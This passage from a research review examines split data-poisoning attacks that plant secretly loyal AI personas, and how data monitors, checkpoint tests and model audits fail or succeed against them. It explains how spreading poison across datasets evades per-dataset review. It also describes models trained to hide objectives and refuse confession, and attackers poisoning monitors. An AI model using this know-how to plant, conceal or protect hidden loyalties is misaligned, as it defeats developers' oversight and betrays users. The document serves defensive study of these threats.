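| Lied when the scenario rewarded it | 63–69% | 22% | 1% | 1% |
| Used a stock phrase typical of Claude | 12% | 42% | 11% | 11% |

GLM also answered politically sensitive questions about China openly 85% of the time as Claude, up from 17%. The researchers conclude that GLM has a separate Claude character, but other prompts had similar effects, which weakens the evidence for this. GLM lied in only 20–40% of cases under any assistant identity, and it gave open answers 62–81% of the time when told that its developer was a Western company. The change in style was more specific to Claude, but it was partly exaggerated. As Claude, GLM wrote "I appreciate" in 61% of its responses, compared with 1% for the real Claude Sonnet 4.6.

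Kimi K3 called itself Claude in 4 of 10 runs without being told to, but telling it that it was Claude changed almost nothing. It behaved about as safely as Claude, but also about as safely as GPT-5.2, and it did not write like Claude. The researchers suggest that any Claude text in its training had merged into its single default persona. The results are equally consistent with Kimi having learned little more than the name. Three days after the first test, Kimi no longer called itself Claude, apparently because Moonshot had changed how it served the model.

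So a model's stated identity is poor evidence of what it has learned. In a split attack, later training could select a planted character that had stayed separate from the default assistant. If the character had merged into the assistant instead, its traits might show in every conversation and make it easier to discover.

An experiment in *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* comes closer to the two-stage mechanism. Researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 answers that Claude or another model had given to everyday questions, after removing examples that named a model or its developer. After training on answers from Claude Sonnet 4, the Olmo 3 32B base model called itself Claude in 52.8% of responses to identity questions, compared with 2.8% after training on human-written answers.

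The researchers think the model had learned both Claude's writing style and its name during pretraining, so the style was enough to bring out the name. In two of three other models they tested, rewriting the answers in a crude "caveman" style removed nearly all of the effect. The effect was also generally stronger in models with more recent pretraining data, which contains more chatbot text. Harmless fine-tuning data can therefore bring out an identity that the model learned from ordinary web text, even if nobody planned it.

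An invented character would lack Claude's long record on the web. Olmo 3's pretraining corpus mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and DeepSeek 65,831 times. Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's answers made the model identify as GPT more often, but fine-tuning on DeepSeek's answers had little effect. If the difference is due to the amount of text, even tens of thousands of mentions may be too few to produce this effect. However, DeepSeek's style may just have been harder to recognise.

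The model also adopted little from Claude beyond the name. After training on Claude's answers, a large Qwen model called itself Claude 40.3% of the time, but when asked about Taiwan, it still described it as an inalienable part of China in all five answers, whereas Claude hedged every time. Qwen's earlier training had given it firm positions on such subjects, and the Claude examples did not contradict them. An attacker who relied on style to activate a loyal character could end up with a model that used the character's name and manner but kept its original loyalties.

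## Tests of data monitoring and model audits

Developers usually check training data one dataset at a time. A careful enough reviewer can find an attack contained in a single dataset. When an attack is split across datasets, a reviewer could correctly judge each one harmless on its own, and the developer could still end up with a disloyal model. The single-attacker illusion that Sanderson and colleagues describe arises for the same reason.

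A made-up example shows how separate tests can miss the danger. Suppose a model favours a certain company in 2% of cases after training on neither the planted documents nor the later examples, 3% after training on the documents alone, 4% after the examples alone and 60% after both. If f is the rate of favouritism, the part of the effect that comes from the combination is

f(both) − f(documents) − f(examples) + f(neither) = 60 − 3 − 4 + 2 = 55 percentage points.

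Someone who tested one dataset at a time would find increases of one and two points, and would probably put them down to chance.

The finished model has trained on both datasets, so an auditor could in principle catch it misbehaving, but would have to guess which behaviour to look for. The table compares the main checks. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model from partway through training.

| Check | What a split attack leaves to find | Main difficulty |
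|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | Descriptions of the character and its loyalty | Trillions of tokens, including plenty of innocent fiction about AI |
| Filtering fine-tuning examples | A pattern of traits across many good answers | No single example is wrong |
| Testing checkpoints | Knowledge of the character | The model may not act as the character yet |
| Auditing the finished model | Disloyal behaviour | The auditor doesn't know the principal or the situations that matter |

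### Monitoring the data

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger tested data monitoring on a secret loyalty. They fine-tuned Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage users with extreme views to commit harmful acts that would help a particular politician. The models did so about 70% of the time in new conversations of this type, but almost never when the user's views were not extreme or when another politician would benefit.

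The researchers then mixed poisoned conversations into ordinary chats at three concentrations. They randomly sampled 100 conversations from each mixture and had a monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5.

| Share of data poisoned | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

Lamerton and Roger conclude that monitoring identifies poisoned samples reliably. The monitor did much better than chance, but "reliably" is a strong word for one correct flag out of three. The samples would have contained roughly 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations, so the monitor gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. The researchers point out, however, that a developer needs to find only one poisoned conversation to start an investigation.

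False alarms become a bigger problem as poisoned examples become rarer. In each mixture, the monitor gave its top rating to two clean conversations, about 2% of the clean total. If the same rates held for Olmo 3's 2.27 million fine-tuning examples, 2,000 of them poisoned, the monitor would flag about 800 poisoned examples and 45,000 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. A second round of review could still find the attack by grouping the flagged examples by subject, because hundreds of conversations promoting one politician would stand out.

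Training the loyalty also takes a lot of data, which helps a monitor detect it. A simple backdoor trained in the same way worked every time after fewer than 1,000 examples, whereas the loyalty took about 60,000 conversations, including examples of when not to act on it. This supports Kwon's view that loyalties take more data than backdoors. An attacker would split the attack to avoid this exposure.

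But these poisoned conversations were openly harmful, and a monitor that rates how concerning each example is would be unlikely to flag the good answers used in a split attack. It could do better if it were told which character to look for. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Phantom Transfer* on the biographical details that other researchers had used to activate a Hitler persona. A language model given a full description of the attack caught all of these examples and wrongly flagged only 0.07% of the clean data. However, Hitler's biography is well known, whereas a defender could learn about an invented character only from the planted documents.

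Draganov and colleagues also found that some traits can pass into a model through data that strong filters have already cleaned.

Filtering the documents is difficult because pretraining corpora are so large. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a corpus of 100 trillion tokens and an attack that needs 250 documents, or about 287,000 tokens. If a filter removes 99.9% of the poison, the attacker has to supply 287 million tokens to compensate, which is only 0.00029% of the corpus. They assume that the filter never removes clean text, but a filter that wrongly removed 0.1% of it would discard 100 billion tokens.

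A developer could instead remove a whole subject without trying to tell poison from harmless text. A filter like the one Tice and colleagues used to remove most discussion of AI would probably catch many documents about an invented AI system. But the model would learn less about AI. An attacker could also get around the filter by making the character human, since *Story Imprinting* found that models also pick up traits from stories about people.

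Monitors are trained models too, and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that an attacker with access to the training pipeline could poison them. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known bad samples in the data to see whether the filters catch them. This would expose a filter that someone had broken or replaced, but not one that misses only samples about a single persona.

### Auditing a model for hidden objectives

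Banerjee and Aarne recommend testing every checkpoint from the end of pretraining through post-training. Testing only for bad behaviour may find nothing at the early checkpoints, because later training can bring out the documents' effects, as it did with the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' software agents. Testing what the model knows about the character may work better at these early checkpoints.

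In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others describe the best-known test of auditing a finished model, a 2025 game in which they challenged teams of researchers to find a model's hidden objective. The game is relevant to split attacks because they also trained the model on synthetic documents and then trained it further.

The hidden objective was to exploit biases in reward models. Anthropic later reproduced the model by following the same three stages. In the first stage, it trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on documents describing 52 such biases. These documents were not formatted as chats, so that this stage would resemble extra pretraining. The finished model pursued its objective in new situations and resisted attempts to expose it through conversation. The designers of the original model had also trained it to conceal its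 objective.

Four teams investigated the original model without knowing its objective. Three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*. *Diff Mining* (2026) puts the effort at tens of researcher-hours. According to Lamerton and Roger, asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, but auditors could recover the objective with sparse autoencoders. These tools break a network's internal activations into a large number of features, many of which people can interpret.

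Starting the training with documents did not make the objective impossible to find. But the teams had good reason to think something was wrong with the model, unlike a developer checking an ordinary one. The objective was also tied to 52 biases, so it could show up in many kinds of answer, whereas a secret loyalty may show up only when the principal's interests are at stake.

Auditing every checkpoint by hand would take too long, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that could chat with the model, analyse data and examine the network's internals. It solved the same game 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

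Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models to compare auditing tools more systematically. Each is a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that plays an invented assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned the behaviour from chats that demonstrated it, and the others from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown it. After training on the documents alone, models showed the behaviour when a prompt told them that they were PRISM-4. This is much like planting an invented AI persona through documents, except that the persona is activated by a prompt rather than by fine-tuning. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using further chats that also demonstrated the behaviour.

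An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most effective tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write the openings of many texts, without chat formatting, for the audited model to continue. With this tool, the investigator succeeded in 83–87% of runs on the models trained with documents. The tool helped much less on the models trained with demonstrations, and hardly at all on those given the stronger of the two kinds of training against confession.

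This helps defenders because a split attack depends on documents, and a model may reproduce what it learned from them when given plain text to continue. A developer could run this test on the pretrained model, before post-training teaches it to hide anything. However, Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models intensively on one narrow subject, which they say may make the behaviours easier to find. The effect of a few thousand documents scattered through trillions of tokens might be much harder to detect. Showing that a model has learned about a disloyal character also does not show that it acts like one. Similarly, Baines and colleagues' chat tests missed a large change in how their models assigned crews.

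Another tool had the model write the user's next message. One of the models gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. When writing as the user, it invented people who said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the investigator identified the favouritism in 14 of 16 runs on the version trained with demonstrations and 15 of 16 on the version trained with documents. In a split attack, the fine-tuning chats would not mention the principal, so the invented users might be ordinary.

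Tools that examine the network's internals helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models with weaker training against confession, but made results slightly worse on models with the stronger training. Even when a tool found useful evidence, the investigator often misread it or followed false leads. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports a 59% success rate on the same models using a small add-on network that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned, compared with 53% for the next-best method in that study.

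Black-box audits, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, did worse than data monitoring in Lamerton and Roger's study. Five standard techniques found nothing until the auditors knew which politician to ask about, and even then they worked in at most 17% of attempts.

Even a defender who knows the attacker's aim may not detect the attack. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested detection methods on a few hundred models with ordinary backdoors. They assumed the defender had the model's weights and knew the backdoor's purpose but lacked the training data. They considered the search hopeless without knowing the purpose, because every model contains countless harmless patterns that resemble backdoors, such as switching to Spanish on request.

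Two methods that searched for prompts likely to make the model misbehave found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A third, which also measured how sharply each candidate word interfered with the parts of the network responsible for refusals, recovered the trigger 42% of the time. It was easier to tell that something was wrong with the models, because they were more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks and their scores on a truthfulness test changed by as much as 10 points. A persona attack may have no trigger word to recover, so a defender would have to rely more on such side effects, which well-made documents might not cause.

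### Comparing models before and after fine-tuning

An auditor who does not know what to look for can check what training has changed in the model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, did this with GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder that divides the model's activations into 2.1 million features. They then measured each feature's average activity on a set of prompts before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much it increased. They turned the top-ranked features up or down to see which ones changed the model's behaviour.

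The most influential pattern was the one associated with morally questionable characters, discussed earlier with the persona selection model. The researchers call it the toxic persona feature, and its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the researchers' main comparison.

The toxic persona feature also gave an earlier warning than behavioural tests. The researchers fine-tuned models on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of insecure code or bad health advice. Behavioural tests found misalignment only when at least 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature became more active when 5% of the examples were bad, while the behavioural tests still gave a score of 0%. If planted personas behave the same way, a developer could notice that fine-tuning had begun to activate one before it affected the model's answers.

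The researchers had several advantages a real auditor would lack. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, they could reproduce it easily, and they compared models before and after a short, narrow round of fine-tuning. When they ranked the features using only the fine-tuning data, without prompts chosen to reveal the misbehaviour, the toxic persona feature and three features linked to sarcasm were still in the top 100. An auditor could read through 100 features but would then have to work out which ones mattered.

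A secretly loyal character would be harder to spot this way, because it is usually polite and helpful. Fine-tuning might strengthen features for politeness and caution, as the developer wanted. The autoencoder might also lack a feature for a character that appears in only a few thousand documents.

Other methods compare two models without relying on a fixed list of features. *Diff Mining* describes one that averages the difference between the models' activations on a reference text, finds the words most closely related to that difference and then pushes the model's output in the same direction. The output can reveal what the model learned in fine-tuning. The method's developers warn that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to detect, so success on them is weak evidence that the method would work on commercial models.

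All these comparisons need a clean starting point, and a split attack may not leave one. If the documents went into pretraining, the model already knows the character before fine-tuning. The models before and after fine-tuning share that knowledge, so it largely cancels out. The comparison can show that fine-tuning made the model use the character more, but not where the character came from. If the documents entered during midtraining, a developer could compare checkpoints from before and after that stage. If they were web pages collected throughout pretraining, there would be no clean checkpoint.

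### Checks that look across stages

A tamper-proof record of all training data would let an investigator connect material from different stages. Banerjee and Aarne suggest storing datasets so that nobody can alter them unnoticed, requiring several people to approve changes, and logging every filter or edit. For web text, the record would include the source and date, and for synthetic text, the model that wrote it. It would also make it harder for an insider to add secret data or delete it after training, as Hughes and colleagues assume an attacker could. Forethought also proposes records as a defence, but neither it nor Banerjee and Aarne test how well they work.

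The text would be cheap to keep. At about four bytes per token, Olmo 3's pretraining corpus comes to some 24 terabytes. Banerjee and Aarne would also like developers to save the model at every training step, which would take far more storage. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 100,000 copies would need 6.4 petabytes. They expect storage on this scale to be a serious bottleneck. The other main drawback is slower work, because researchers would need approval for changes they now make freely. Banerjee and Aarne think this friction is preventing companies from adopting such measures.

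A developer with good records could look for unusual combinations of traits in the fine-tuning examples, search the pretraining corpus for documents that describe a character with those traits, and then read what else those documents contain about the character. In Li and colleagues' cheese experiment, such a search would have exposed the link to patriotism. The Google DeepMind team's tool for finding patterns across batches of examples could provide the starting point.

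Counting names in a corpus is already practical, as the counts of ChatGPT and DeepSeek mentions in Olmo 3's data show. Finding every document that describes a certain kind of character is harder, because a keyword search would miss paraphrases. A developer would probably have to run a language model over all 3.87 billion documents to index them by meaning. Banerjee and Aarne list finding the data behind a known bad behaviour as an open problem, though an easier one than general filtering. A search for a character whose only visible traits are politeness and caution would return far too many documents for anyone to read.

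Even an incomplete search could reduce the number of conversations an audit needs by suggesting possible principals. Lamerton and Roger propose testing every combination of principal and activating condition, with perhaps 20 automated audit conversations for each. Testing 100 principals and 10 conditions would take 20,000 conversations, but a search that narrowed the list to five principals would cut this to 1,000. The auditor would also need matched controls, such as similar politicians or rival companies, because models without any loyalty sometimes give answers that look loyal. When Lamerton and Roger told the auditing system everything about the loyalty and then substituted four other politicians, the real principal stood out on three of four measures.

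The most direct way to detect an interaction between stages is to train comparison models with one stage removed or replaced. Li and colleagues and Sanderson and colleagues did this to study how the stages interact, but they knew which behaviour to measure. A defender who did not know this would have to compare the models across a wide range of tasks and look for any difference that neither dataset could explain on its own.

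The compute needed depends on which stage the developer replaces. Repeating post-training with different examples takes fairly little. Leaving out midtraining means repeating every later stage, but Olmo 3's midtraining text is less than 2% the size of its pretraining text. Replacing the pretraining data means repeating almost all of the training, which few developers could afford just for a test.

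Testing smaller models would cost less, but the results could be misleading, because documents that shape a large model may have no effect on a small one, as in Baines and colleagues' shipping experiments. The developer could also take an older model, pretrained before the suspicious documents appeared, and fine-tune it on the new data. If the older and newer models then had very different loyalties, the developer would have a reason to investigate, although the two would also differ in many ways unrelated to poisoning.

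### How Forethought ranks the defences

In January 2026, Forethought set out three plans for research on catastrophic data poisoning, based on how much security AI companies might have.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of the trained model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protection against swapping a deployed model for another | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tamper-proof tracking of all training data | Yes | No | No |
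| Suggested share of additional research effort | About 40% | About 55% | About 5% |

Forethought considers Plan A the best long-term protection. It expects audits without data tracking to eventually prove insufficient, and would use Plan B only until companies can implement Plan A. It suspected that the leading companies were still at Plan C, under which an attacker would not need to poison anything because they could replace a model that had passed its audit with a secretly loyal one.

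Plan B still gets the largest share of research effort because companies may have nothing better if superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Defenders would be in a weaker position under this plan, so Forethought suggests giving them other advantages, such as more computing power, the last round of training before release, or secrecy about how they audit. They could also limit what a deployed model can do, which might prevent harm even if they never discovered the loyalty.

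Forethought also believed that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in models of the time. Lamerton and Roger's results, published that May, make this look too optimistic for loyalties that appear only under narrow conditions. Auditors would have many more chances to notice a loyalty that influenced every conversation.

Plan A would not necessarily stop a split attack, because a company could track all of its data and still review each dataset separately. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining records of where data came from, audits of whole datasets and audits of the trained model. Against a split attack, these would help most if investigators could use what they found in one to guide their search in another. For example, they could follow up an odd answer from the finished model by checking the fine-tuning examples, then use a pattern in those examples to find the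 documents.
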